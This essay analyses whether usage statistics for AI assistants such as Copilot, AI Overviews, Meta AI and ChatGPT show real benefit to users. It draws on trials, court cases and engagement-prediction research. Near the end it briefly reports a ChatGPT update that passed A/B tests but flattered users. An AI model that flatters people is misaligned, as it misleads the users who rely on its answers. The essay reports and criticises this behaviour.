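Employees generally have to type a question to Copilot, which takes more deliberate effort than scrolling past a search summary. The average number of queries per user rose between the January and April calls, even though the number of paid seats grew by about a third. Adding users would normally lower the average, because new users are often less keen than early ones. If active users grew as fast as seats did, total queries rose by about 60% in three months. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes 30 Million Paid Seats*, Law (2026) takes the comparison with Outlook and Teams as a sign that Copilot has become a habit and people are no longer just trying it out.

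This is probably the best evidence of benefit among the figures Microsoft publishes. People who got nothing from Copilot would have little reason to keep asking it questions, unless their employer expected them to.

Average use per user can rise even while total use falls, because the average depends on who counts as a user. Suppose that 60 employees ask 20 questions a week each and another 40 ask two each. The average is 12.8. If the 40 give up and the company counts only active users, the average rises to 20, although the total number of questions has fallen by 6%. The growth in daily users makes this an unlikely explanation for Copilot as a whole, but that growth comes partly from the new seats. The share of licence holders who use Copilot on a typical day would avoid both problems.

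People may also ask more questions because the first answers were poor, though Microsoft's satisfaction scores are evidence against this. The company said in July that the scores had doubled over three quarters, and in October that they had risen by nearly another 20%. Satisfaction is a closer measure of benefit than the number of queries. However, a doubling could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%, and people who have stopped using Copilot are unlikely to be rating it.

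The comparison with Outlook is hard to interpret because "weekly engagement" could mean the share of people who open a program at least once a week, the number of days they open it, or the time they spend in it. By the first measure, someone who asks Copilot one question a week counts the same as someone who reads 300 emails in Outlook. Outlook is also an odd standard for benefit, because people open work email when colleagues write to them, and many would like less of it.

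Microsoft also says that customers now take days instead of months to reach "high usage", which it defines as monthly active usage above 80% among a customer's users. An employee who tries Copilot once in a month presumably counts as active. People have to use Copilot to judge its value, and few can do so within days, so reaching 80% that quickly mostly shows that the employer introduced it effectively. Retention among the same employees six months later would better indicate whether Copilot benefits them.

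Some of the figures are for features that are on by default. In October Nadella said that 90% of Copilot queries used "auto mode", in which the software decides which AI model should answer. In April Microsoft had described automatic routing between models as part of Copilot's default chat. If people have to change a setting to avoid auto mode, many of those queries could come from people who have never noticed it. Also in April, Microsoft made Agent Mode, in which Copilot carries out a series of edits by itself, the default way of using Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. That came too late to affect the 20% rise in queries per user for the quarter that ended in March, but it may have contributed to later figures.

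Other figures combine several products or don't specify a
period. Directions on Microsoft (2025) noted that in October 2025 Microsoft reported 150 million monthly users for its whole "family of Copilots and agents" but did not disclose sales of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The family includes GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, and a separate product for security staff. In July 2026 Microsoft said that GitHub Copilot had 50 million users, without saying whether they had used it that month or at any time since its launch.

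### When customers pay for each use

Microsoft has begun to charge for some of Copilot's more demanding work by usage. Nadella says this ties spending "directly to the value these agents deliver". A customer who pays for each task has a reason to stop when tasks aren't worth the price, so this spending should be better evidence of benefit than spending on seats, which cost the same whether or not anyone uses them.

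Millward reports that Microsoft planned to switch usage-based billing on by default from 1 December 2026 for Copilot Business, its licence for organisations with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user a month, and the resellers who manage these licences can set it to zero. A small firm that never looks at the setting could start paying for extra use without deciding to. The employee who starts a task also usually doesn't pay for it. Spending that continues after a firm has seen several itemised bills, or chosen its own limit, would be more convincing evidence of benefit.

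### Targets and leaderboards

Some employers set targets for how often staff use AI, or rank them on a leaderboard. This can help if people are reluctant to try a product that would save them time. But an employee who has to make 20 queries a week can reach the target by asking Copilot to rewrite emails that were already finished. How often people choose to open an assistant is otherwise the best kind of usage figure, but such targets undermine it by giving employees a reason to open the assistant even when it doesn't help them.

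On the October call, Nadella said that Microsoft didn't want customers to feel they were "token-maxxing", which means maximizing AI use at the expense of results. Use is measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. An employer that sets a target for AI use could learn more by dropping it and checking how much people still use the assistant a few months later.

### Google, Meta and ChatGPT

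Google's count of more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews is much weaker evidence of benefit than Microsoft's query figures, because the summaries appear automatically. Users can't turn them off, so there is no opt-out rate to examine. The nearest substitute might be how often people choose the filter for web links. Anyone who selects it search after search is probably avoiding the summaries, although many others may dislike them without knowing about the filter. Inferring benefit would also require comparing people who see the summaries with similar people who don't, as some of the trials in the next section do.

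Google also counts monthly users of its Gemini app, a chatbot that people have to open or call up, which makes each use more deliberate. Gemini is already installed on many Android phones, where people can start it with a button that once opened an older Google assistant. iPhone owners have to download the app. Google could publish separate retention figures for the two groups. Good retention among iPhone users would be fairly strong evidence that people who seek Gemini out find it useful. Among Android owners, the number who had opened the app on purpose and kept doing so would matter more.

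Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook and Messenger. In May 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta AI had a billion monthly users. Some people may have found it convenient to have a chatbot in apps they already used. Others may have triggered it by accident while looking for a contact, since the apps' search bars can also send questions to the assistant. Counting only people who sent it several messages on several different days would exclude most accidental use, but would still include people who gain little from Meta AI because they would have used another chatbot just as happily.

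ChatGPT is a useful comparison because OpenAI had no widely used phone, browser or office software to put it in. Most early users had to visit a website or install an app. The analyst Greg DeMichillie points out in Foley's article that OpenAI had claimed roughly 35 million paying users by the summer of 2025, though most were consumers. Copilot had 15 million paid seats about six months later, even though Microsoft was selling it to people who already used Office. DeMichillie concludes that Office gave Microsoft little advantage in getting people to pay. The comparison is rough, because individuals and large employers buy in different ways, and Copilot's seats have since doubled. But there is stronger evidence that people value a product when they seek it out and pay for it themselves than when their employer provides it.

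ChatGPT now benefits from preinstallation too. In December 2024 Apple made it available through Siri, the iPhone's voice assistant, although people had to turn the connection on. OpenAI also sells licences to employers and universities, whose staff and students may get ChatGPT without asking for it. Usage totals for ChatGPT therefore include both people who sought it out and people who were given it. Even those who sought it out may have tried nothing else. They may value ChatGPT but still be better off with a rival, like the Google users who underestimated Bing until they used it.

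### The Firefox switch that few people used

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has published a rough opt-out rate for its AI features, which most companies don't do. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became its chief executive in December 2025 and faced a backlash after talking about bringing AI into Firefox. Mozilla then rushed out AI Controls, which lets users turn off some or all of the browser's AI features. Enzor-DeMeo (2026) reports in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that in the following months about 1% of users turned off all the AI features and 3% turned off particular ones, so roughly 96% changed nothing.

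One explanation is that most users accept the features. Enzor-DeMeo describes them as optional, so people can generally ignore the ones they don't need, and he says most people found value in tools such as translation. Firefox users are also more likely than most to change a setting they dislike, since many of them already rejected one default by installing Firefox on a computer that came with another browser. If the features had seriously annoyed a large share of these users, more than 4% would probably have used the switches, especially after a public argument about AI in Firefox.

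The other explanation is inertia. Many people may never have heard of AI Controls, and others may have disliked the features but not enough to look for the setting. Some of the people who objected most may also have left Firefox before AI Controls arrived, so the figures would not include them.

The 4% opt-out rate isn't enough to choose between these explanations because it doesn't show how many users considered the choice. If 80% of users knew about the switches and thought about using them, only one in 20 of those people turned anything off, which would suggest wide acceptance. If only 5% did, four in five of them turned something off. Results with the features off by default could help distinguish these cases, but Mozilla hasn't published any.

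Counting how many people opened the AI Controls page wouldn't fully solve this, since people who want to turn something off are the most likely to go there. Mozilla could instead require a random sample of users to choose whether to have each feature. It could also ship the features switched off to another random group and see who turned them on. Either test would need to wait until people had tried the features.

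The differences between features are more informative than the total. Enzor-DeMeo reports that people were more likely to turn off features that felt closer to generative AI, which produces new text or images, than features such as translation. Inattention alone would not produce this difference, because the same people had switches for both. Generative features were less welcome, at least among the people who made a choice, but this doesn't show that most users dislike them.

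Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people love AI. He cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 59% of American adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The survey doesn't show whether people find AI features useful either, because a person can distrust the industry and still find a translation tool useful. He concludes that being able to opt out matters most to users. He may be right, since people can value an option they never use, but the low number of people who used the switches is not evidence for it.

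### Copilot in Australian home subscriptions

A court case in Australia concerns whether customers knew they had an alternative. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family subscriptions there and announced higher prices. The Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 a year, and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Subscriptions renewed automatically at the new price unless customers acted.

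The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in October 2025 for allegedly misleading about 2.7 million customers. Two emails and a blog post told subscribers about the new price and how to cancel. They did not mention the Classic plans, which kept the old features and price without Copilot. Subscribers found out about these plans only after selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. In its court filing, the *Concise Statement* (2025), the ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid the Classic plans on purpose to increase the uptake of Copilot, knowing that many consumers were sceptical of it.

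Renewing under these conditions is almost no evidence that people wanted Copilot. At most, it shows that those who read the emails preferred the more expensive plan to losing Word, Excel and their other software, so even an attentive person who disliked Copilot might well have renewed. In the earlier examples, people knew about the alternative or could at least have found it in the settings, but here finding it meant starting to cancel a service they wanted to keep.

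The higher price could also make demand for AI look stronger than it was. Microsoft extended the change to other countries in January 2025, with different price rises. In April 2026 it reported that revenue from its consumer subscriptions had grown by 33% in a year while the number of subscriptions had grown by only 7%. Revenue per subscription had therefore risen by about 24%. Some subscribers presumably thought Copilot was worth the extra money, but the revenue includes everyone who simply renewed. (The paid Copilot seats that Microsoft reports for businesses do not include these people.)

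In November 2025 Microsoft apologised, saying "In hindsight, we could have been clearer", in a statement quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. It emailed subscribers about the cheaper plans and offered a refund to those who switched. Subscribers had until the end of the year to switch, and the refunds covered payments made after 30 November 2024, according to The Nightly's *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*.

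The number of people who switched would be very informative, but it is apparently not public. iTnews reported that, when the offer began, nobody knew how many people would accept it. According to iTnews' *M365 portal buckling as demand for Copilot refunds soar*, demand was high enough to lengthen customer support queues, and one reader said that Microsoft had refused a request to switch. Another couldn't find the Classic plan after following the link in the email. The long queues show that many of the 2.7 million wanted to switch, but not what share.

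Even an exact count of who stayed and who switched would need careful interpretation. Subscribers who did nothing after the email stayed on the Copilot plan, so those who stayed would include people who weren't paying attention. A Personal subscriber who valued Copilot at A$30 a year would sensibly switch to save A$50, even though Copilot benefited them. If people who had read and understood the offer still chose to pay the extra A$50, that would be much better evidence that customers value Copilot than automatic renewals are.

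Microsoft has since filed its defence. According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, the company accepts that neither the emails nor the blog post mentioned the Classic plans. Microsoft argues that customers who subscribe to software expect it to change and pay to receive the latest innovations. It describes the Classic plans as a temporary offer, without future AI updates, to keep customers who were about to leave, and says it told subscribers about them in a support article and another blog post in January 2025. By then subscribers could also turn Copilot off, though that would not have restored the old price.

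Automatic renewal isn't a choice in favour of Copilot, though the point about change has some force, since few people want to approve every new feature in Word. Maddocks thinks Microsoft will struggle to persuade the court that it didn't need to mention a cheaper plan when it told customers about their options. The court had not ruled when the firm published its analysis in July 2026. The refund offer was not part of a settlement, and the ACCC continued to seek penalties and compensation after it was made.

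Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation on 27 July 2026. Subscribers there got Copilot at no extra cost until their current subscription ended, then moved automatically to a more expensive plan, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*. The CMA has made no finding and expects to gather evidence until December, according to its *Microsoft* (2026) case page. If either regulator publishes the number of customers who switched after learning about the cheaper plan, that figure would be a rare public measure of how many people had been paying for an AI assistant only because it was the default.

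## Experiments that measure what users gain from AI assistants

To measure how much a product helps the customers who stay with a default, researchers have to compare them with people who don't have the product. Even an exact count of the customers who leave the default wouldn't show this.

For AI Overviews, Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, made this comparison without Google's help. They recruited American adults through Prolific in January 2026. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser, and their browsing history had to show that they used the computer for more than paid surveys. The 1,065 people who qualified had a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. It also randomly assigned each person to one of three groups:

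- The control group (396 people) saw Google's usual results, including any AI Overviews.
- The hidden-summary group (374 people) saw the same results without the AI Overviews. The extension moved the other results up to fill the space.
- The AI Mode group (295 people) went to Google's AI Mode for every search.

Agarwal and Sen released their first results in April 2026 and revised them slightly in June. The figures here are the revised ones, as reported by PPC Land. Google chose to show a summary on about 41% of searches. On those searches, people made an average of 0.37 clicks to outside websites when they saw the summary and 0.62 when the extension hid it, so the summaries cut clicks by about 40%. They also raised the share of searches that led to no outside website from 54% to 73%. On searches where Google had no summary to show, the two groups clicked about equally often, so the extension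 doesn't seem to have changed their behaviour in other ways.

At the end of the experiment, participants rated their satisfaction with Google Search, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Average ratings were about 4 out of 5 and nearly identical in the control group and the hidden-summary group. More than 95% of people in each group said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

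### Whether the summaries gave people nothing

Agarwal and Sen conclude that AI Overviews take visitors away from publishers without measurably improving search for users. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, uses the study to argue for regulation and says that users report no measurable gain in return for what publishers lose.

The ratings are good evidence against a large benefit. The summaries disappeared from about four searches in ten, and hardly anyone noticed. People would probably have missed something they found very valuable. The survey could also detect a big change, because the AI Mode group gave much lower ratings.

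But the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. In the April version, people who stayed for the full two weeks ran about 98 searches each, and hiding the summaries led to 7.6 more website visits per person. If each of those visits took a minute longer than reading a summary, the summaries saved about eight minutes in two weeks, or roughly half a minute a day. Few people would remember that when they rated Google on a five-point scale. Agarwal made a similar point in a podcast interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. A saving this small could still be real, and it would add up across a very large number of users.

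Timing people would be a more direct test than asking them. Agarwal and Sen's pre-registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (2026), listed time spent on the search page and time spent on the websites people visit among its main outcomes. Together, these would show whether people finish sooner with a summary. The main results in the April version covered only clicks.

The survey also can't measure accuracy, so the equal ratings could hide a harm as well as a gain.

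The fall in clicks shows that people relied on the summaries, which is some evidence that they found what they wanted, but a search without a click can also mean that the person gave up. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) asked trained judges at Microsoft to review records and videos of search sessions. The judges rated 53% of the searches without a click as successful, and 6.5% of the searches with a click as unsuccessful. The sample deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these rates aren't typical, and the judges had to infer success from what people did. Still, a missing click is a poor sign of either success or failure.

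Agarwal's explanation is that people read whatever Google puts at the top of the page and are equally happy to visit websites when there is no summary. The results fit this. When the summary was at the top, people made 0.32 clicks per search with it and 0.60 without it. When it was lower down, hiding it made no difference (0.68 and 0.69). But Google decides where each summary goes, so the searches with a summary at the top may be the ones a summary answers best.

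If Agarwal is right, the summaries and the websites are about equally useful to most people, and how many people use the summaries mostly depends on where Google places them. Users' own judgement may also matter. Hiding the summaries raised clicks by about 0.28 per search among people who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with AI tools, and by 0.15 among everyone else. The people who relied on the summaries most may know how to benefit from them, or they may just be more trusting.

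### Google's defence

Google had already disputed earlier findings of this kind. In 2025 the Pew Research Center reported that people clicked a traditional link on 8% of visits to a results page with an AI summary, compared with 15% without one. According to PPC Land, Google called the method flawed and the searches unrepresentative, and said that AI features help people ask more questions. Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, also said that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the past year and that Google was sending more "quality clicks", meaning visits where people stay on the page instead of quickly returning to the results (Business Today, *Google denies AI Overviews are cutting website traffic in new report*, 2025).

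The objection to Pew's method applies less to Agarwal and Sen's experiment, because they assigned people at random and studied the searches those people actually made. After two weeks, they swapped the two main groups among the roughly 60% of participants who had kept the extension, and again found more clicks when the summaries were hidden. However, the participants all used Chrome on a computer, and people who join survey panels may not search like everyone else.

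The experiment doesn't settle whether summaries lead people to search more. Hiding them lowered the number of searches by an estimated 5 per person over two weeks. The standard error in the April version implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 22 to a rise of about 12, so a moderate effect in Google's favour is possible. More searches wouldn't necessarily mean that users benefit more, though.

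The revised study tested the claim about quality clicks more directly. Visitors in the two groups spent about as long on the page and were about equally likely to leave within ten seconds or press the back button. If the summaries had mainly replaced pointless visits, the remaining visits should have been longer and less likely to end at once. Agarwal and Sen see this similarity as evidence against Google's claim, and from a publisher's point of view it is. For users it may be good news, because a summary that replaces a visit of ordinary length saves more time than one that replaces a visit of a few seconds.

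### When every search goes to AI Mode

People in the AI Mode group were much more likely to remove the extension, and many installed another one that forced Google to show ordinary web results. Compared with the control group, those who stayed rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower, the quality of information 1.15 points lower and the ease of finding it 0.87 points lower. The true effect was probably worse, because the people who disliked AI Mode most had likely left before the survey.

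A second experiment, by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, got similar results from 1,100 Google users. Lazuk (2026) summarises the findings in *Examining New Research*. When people could use only AI Mode, they trusted Google's information less, found search less useful and felt less in control. The share who used a competing search engine rose by 11.2 percentage points. People had fewer search sessions but spent more time in each, so reporting only time per session would have made AI Mode look like an improvement.

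The low ratings are evidence about making AI Mode the default for everything, and they don't show that it is a bad product. The experiments sent people there even when they only wanted to reach a particular website, where a written answer mostly gets in the way. Someone who opens AI Mode to compare three kinds of heat pump might find it very useful.

The dropouts also support the view that continued use reveals benefit. When the change was large and annoying, people noticed, and many found a way around it within two weeks, even though leaving the study early could cost them a bonus. Hiding or showing a summary was too small a change to prompt this response. Users can therefore protect themselves fairly well against an assistant that makes a familiar task obviously worse, but small gains and losses may not change how much they use it.

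### Measured time at work

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) report a much larger trial of Copilot, covering 7,137 employees at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. All of them relied heavily on Microsoft's office software for their work, and about half, chosen at random, received Copilot. The software recorded how long people spent on email, meetings and documents from several months before the trial until about six months after it began, so the results don't depend on anyone's memory.

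The table's third column compares everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who wasn't. The last column estimates the effect on regular users, meaning people who used it in at least half of the weeks.

| Outcome | Average before the trial | Effect of access | Estimated effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours a week on email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email conversations replied to a week | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
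| Hours a week in Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Documents finished a week | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |
| Days to finish a document with colleagues | 12.0 | −1.7 | −3.0 |

Only the changes in email time and in the time to finish shared documents were statistically significant. On average, people with access spent about 15 minutes less on email per working day. They replied to about as many conversations as before, and no more slowly, so they apparently didn't save time by neglecting their email. They also spent less time on email outside working hours. This is good evidence that Copilot shortened a tedious part of the job.

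The 3.6-hour estimate needs more caution. Dillon and colleagues assumed that the whole effect of access came from people who became regular users because they were given access. If occasional users also saved some time, the estimate for regular users is too high. The 1.3-hour estimate doesn't depend on this assumption.

Some of the time people spent on email may also have moved to Copilot's separate chat window. The software started counting email time when someone opened a message, so it might not have counted time spent reading message summaries in the chat window. Dillon and colleagues also could not see what people wrote or how good it was. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the company's marketing team recruited the firms.

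It isn't clear what people did with the time they saved. They gained about 1.4 hours a week in email-free blocks of at least half an hour, but they didn't finish noticeably more documents. Dillon and colleagues cite a Danish study in which chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or working hours, and suggest that employees may be eager to use these tools even when their earnings don't rise. An employee who spends less of the evening on email benefits even if the employer sees no extra output.

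Output is easier to count in some jobs, such as customer support. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon et al., 2025), an earlier report on the Copilot trial, cites a study in which an AI assistant helped support agents resolve 14% more issues an hour. That is closer to a measure of what an employer gains, and it doesn't show whether the agents were better off.

### Time that people think they save

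Many workplace evaluations ask employees how much time an assistant saves them. In a British government trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants used Copilot and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. This may be consistent with the 15 minutes in Microsoft's trial, which covered only email. But the civil servants estimated their own savings, and nobody measured what they would have done without Copilot.

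Britain's Department for Business and Trade gave Copilot to 1,000 staff, asked them about it, and compared users with non-users on a few tasks. Users summarised reports and wrote emails somewhat faster and better. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately, and made slides faster but worse. Most users were satisfied with Copilot, but the department found no evidence that the time savings had made it more productive. The comparison involved few people, so the results for particular tasks are uncertain, but users' satisfaction clearly didn't show which tasks Copilot helped with and which it hindered.

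The best-known example of users misjudging how much time AI saves them comes from a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also cites this result.

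These programmers used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant.

METR thought even these figures probably understated the gain. By then many programmers didn't want to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others held back tasks they would have hated to do without it. The tasks that remained were probably the ones where AI helped least. Strong demand for a product can make its benefit harder to measure, because the people who gain most refuse to go without it.

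Their refusal is fairly good evidence that AI was valuable to them, but it doesn't show how much time they saved. Programmers in the original trial had felt faster too, and a tool can make work more pleasant without making it quicker.

Yu and colleagues found the same gap on much smaller tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. In one of their three studies, they randomly assigned people to do the tasks alone or with a chatbot, and asked a separate group to predict how long each would take. That group predicted that the chatbot would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5 seconds, a saving that could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, the chatbot made people about 10 seconds slower, largely because typing or pasting in the request took longer than doing the task.

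But the chatbot did make the tasks feel easier. People rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale when they used it and 2.36 when they worked alone. The reduction was smaller than others had predicted, but it is still a benefit, and some people may knowingly choose less effort over speed. In a different study, where people could choose whether to use the chatbot, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't. That comparison is less reliable, because people who chose the chatbot may have found the tasks harder to begin with.

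Features that run automatically avoid the time lost on typing requests. A search summary appears without a separate request, so it could save time on a simple question even where opening a chatbot would waste it. But usage figures for default features are hard to interpret for the same reason, because people don't have to request the feature to be counted as using it.

### How much people would need to be paid

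The payment people would need to give up an assistant can include benefits that measures of time and ratings miss, such as a pleasant conversation or relief from a dull task. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that Americans who used generative AI would need an average of $98 to go without it for a month. Across about 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year, most of which does not appear in company revenue because many people use these products for free. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the value at $172 billion a year by early 2026 and reported that the value to the median user had tripled in a year.

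These estimates are the strongest evidence that people who use AI benefit a lot from it. But they depend on people knowing what they would lose, and someone who overestimates how much time a chatbot saves would presumably ask for too much. An average can also be high because a minority of users ask for very large sums.

The $98 should not be credited to any one product, because the question was about giving up generative AI altogether, and a person who loses one assistant can usually switch to another. Search engines show how large the difference can be. In a 2017 survey by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers, the median American would have needed about $17,500 to give up every search engine for a year. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the typical Chrome user needed only $3.20 to use Bing instead of Google for two weeks, or about $83 a year.

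The value of an AI summary in search results also depends on what else is available. Without the summary, people can still use the ordinary results below it or open a chatbot in another tab. They might ask for a lot of money to give up all of these but very little to give up the summary alone. Agarwal and Sen found that hardly anyone noticed when the summary was missing, which suggests that people place little value on it, though the study didn't have them name a price.

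Defaults also bring in people who value a product less. Suppose that 30 people in 100 would choose an assistant and that it is worth $20 a month to each of them, for a total benefit of $600 a month. If the company then switches it on for everyone, and it is worth $1 a month to each of the other 70, the number of users more than triples but the total benefit rises only to $670. If those 70 instead find the assistant a slight nuisance, equivalent to losing $2 a month each, the total falls to $460.

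People who choose an assistant therefore tend to value it more than people who get it by default, even when the product is identical. A company would greatly overstate the benefit if it multiplied the average value among people who sought out its assistant by the number of people who received it. A survey taken on the day of the switch could instead understate the benefit, because some of the 70 may come to value the assistant more after trying it.

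### Where use and benefit agree

In their trial, Dillon and colleagues recorded both how much people used Copilot and how their work changed. About 90% of people with access tried Copilot at least once. Weekly use peaked at 55% soon after they got it and settled at around 37% in the last two months. Nobody had to use it for any particular task, so 37% is probably the better guide to how many people found it useful at the time. The tools have improved since then, and more people might keep using them today.

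People with access to Copilot used it in an average of 6% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. The firm people worked for explained about 26% of the variation in use between individuals, while their earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 12%. Training and pressure from managers could account for some of the difference between firms, so high use at one firm is weak evidence that Copilot suits the work there better than work elsewhere.

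People used Copilot most in Teams, where it can summarise a meeting or answer questions about what someone has just said, but they spent as long in meetings as before. They used it less in email, where the time savings were clearest. If time were the only benefit that mattered, ranking these features by use would put them in the wrong order.

However, the organiser decides how long a meeting lasts, whether or not one participant has an AI assistant. Dillon and colleagues point out that Copilot may let people concentrate on the discussion instead of taking notes, which wouldn't shorten the meeting. People with access were also slightly more likely to arrive late or leave early, perhaps because they could read the summary afterwards. The usage figures for Teams may therefore reflect a real benefit that doesn't show up in the time spent in meetings.

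Repeated use is weaker evidence of benefit when people keep using a tool partly because they have used it before. In the last of their studies, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with a chatbot or alone. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had been required to use it, for only a few minutes, chose it for 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also more inclined to believe that it was faster, although on easy tasks it generally wasn't. The study lasted one session, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed their mistake after a month.

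The experiments support treating use as evidence of benefit when people open an assistant themselves, use it for tasks where they can tell whether it helped, and keep using it after the novelty has worn off. Even then, use is weak evidence of how much time they save, which people judge badly even just after finishing the task. When an assistant appears automatically beside something that works nearly as well, as AI Overviews do, heavy use is consistent with either a small gain or a small loss.

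## Evaluating models with usage data

The trials of Copilot and AI Overviews compared people who had an AI product with people who didn't. A company choosing between two versions of a model usually runs an A/B test, in which it randomly gives each user one version and compares what the two groups do.

Suppose an assistant is on by default. In a given week, 30% of people with the current model ask it something, compared with 33% of people with a new model. The default may have led many of these people to use the assistant, but its effect was the same in both groups, so it can't explain the gap of 3 percentage points. If the gap is too large to be due to chance, the new model caused it.

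An A/B test between two models doesn't show whether either is better than no assistant. If a task takes 10 minutes without an assistant, 12 with the current model and 11 with the new one, the new model does better in the test even though it adds a minute to the task. A company could improve its assistant through a long series of such tests and never learn whether people would be better off without it. But if an earlier trial has shown that the current model saves people time, an A/B test that also measures time can show how much more the new one saves.

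The default also affects the result indirectly, because it determines who is in the test. If the new model saves two minutes for people who pay attention to the assistant, but only one in ten does, the average saving is 12 seconds. The average could be much higher if the assistant were off by default and only keen users turned it on.

Outcomes for users matter too, because people may prefer a model that isn't good for them. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when a ChatGPT update that had done well in A/B tests turned out to flatter users.

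### Predicting engagement at Meta

A/B tests are slow. At Meta, each one takes seven days, and there is room to test only a few of the versions that teams would like to compare. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe how the company predicts the results in advance for a conversational assistant. The method has three steps:

- A classifier learns from past conversations to estimate how likely a user is to come back and start a new session within six hours.
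- Each new version of the assistant answers the same 4,832 prompts, taken from past conversations. The classifier scores the answers, and the average is compared with that of the current version.
- A formula fitted to earlier A/B tests turns the difference in scores, along with three other features, into a predicted change in engagement. Li and colleagues check the prediction against the change over seven days in a real A/B test.

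Another feature is whether the new version belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier. The remaining two appear to be how long the answers are and how heavily they are formatted.

Li and colleagues fixed the formula before applying it to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. Engagement changed significantly in 68 of them. The table shows how many of these changes the classifier and the full method each predicted correctly, and how often each predicted the wrong direction.

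| Versions compared | Significant changes | Classifier alone: right | Classifier alone: wrong direction | Full method: right | Full method: wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability tier | 33 | 23 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Different tiers | 35 | 1 | 31 | 33 | 0 |
| All | 68 | 24 | 31 | 58 | 0 |

The full method also predicted 17 changes where the A/B test found no significant change. Its F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed changes, was 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the classifier alone. This is impressive for predicting engagement, but Li and colleagues chose how to analyse the data after the outcomes were known.

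Most of the improvement came from comparisons between tiers. Meta mainly uses the method to choose between training checkpoints (saved stages of a model's training) and between system prompts, which usually belong to the same tier. Within a tier, the full method had an F1 score of 66.7% and the classifier alone had 63.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

When the versions came from different tiers, two reasonable measures of engagement nearly always gave opposite results. The version whose answers the classifier rated more likely to bring people back within six hours had lower engagement over the week. Perhaps people return quickly to repeat a question that a weaker model answered badly. The classifier may also have misjudged answers unlike those it was trained on.

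Li and colleagues write that "engagement is not user welfare". A person may return within six hours because the assistant helped or because it didn't, and a company that optimises for return visits could make interactions needlessly long. They therefore use the predictions only to decide which versions to test first, and base launch decisions on A/B tests and human review.

This is a sensible limit, but the A/B tests also measure engagement, so unless Meta measured something else too, they wouldn't detect a version that kept people busy without helping them. A version that answers everything properly the first time might lower engagement and never reach a test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could discard a version that would have helped users.

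### A coaching tool with few returning users

*Conversation Coach* (Wu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) draws a more confident conclusion from a return rate. The researchers, who work at Amazon, built a tool that lets managers practise difficult conversations aloud with a simulated employee. More than 40,000 managers used it over six months. The paper says a return rate of 22% and a median session of 135 seconds "confirm substantive engagement".

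The same figures could support the opposite conclusion. Managers averaged only about 1.35 sessions each, and most never came back after the first. They reached the end of the conversation in 36% of the sessions in which they began to practise. They asked for feedback in 23% of those completed sessions, or about 8% of all sessions with any practice.

A low return rate doesn't mean the tool failed, either. Someone who has one difficult review to deliver each year may need to practise only once. Wu and colleagues' data on when and why managers used the tool are better evidence. Use rose to four times its average in the two weeks before review deadlines, and employees with the lowest performance ratings made up 43.3% of the employees managers practised for, nearly twice their usual share. Managers apparently expected the tool to help with their hardest conversations.

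It is unknown whether the practice helped. Wu and colleagues compared employees whose managers had practised with similar employees whose managers hadn't, and found a difference of 4.3 percentage points in job satisfaction, but the sample was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 13 points. They concede in their conclusion that "adoption alone does not establish coaching effectiveness".

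They also suggest that the return rate shows managers could tolerate the tool's slow replies, which took a median of 4.2 seconds to begin. Another version took 1.4 seconds but was worse at staying in character. An A/B test could show which version managers return to more often, but testing whether practice improves real conversations would require a group of managers without the tool.

### What usage can reveal

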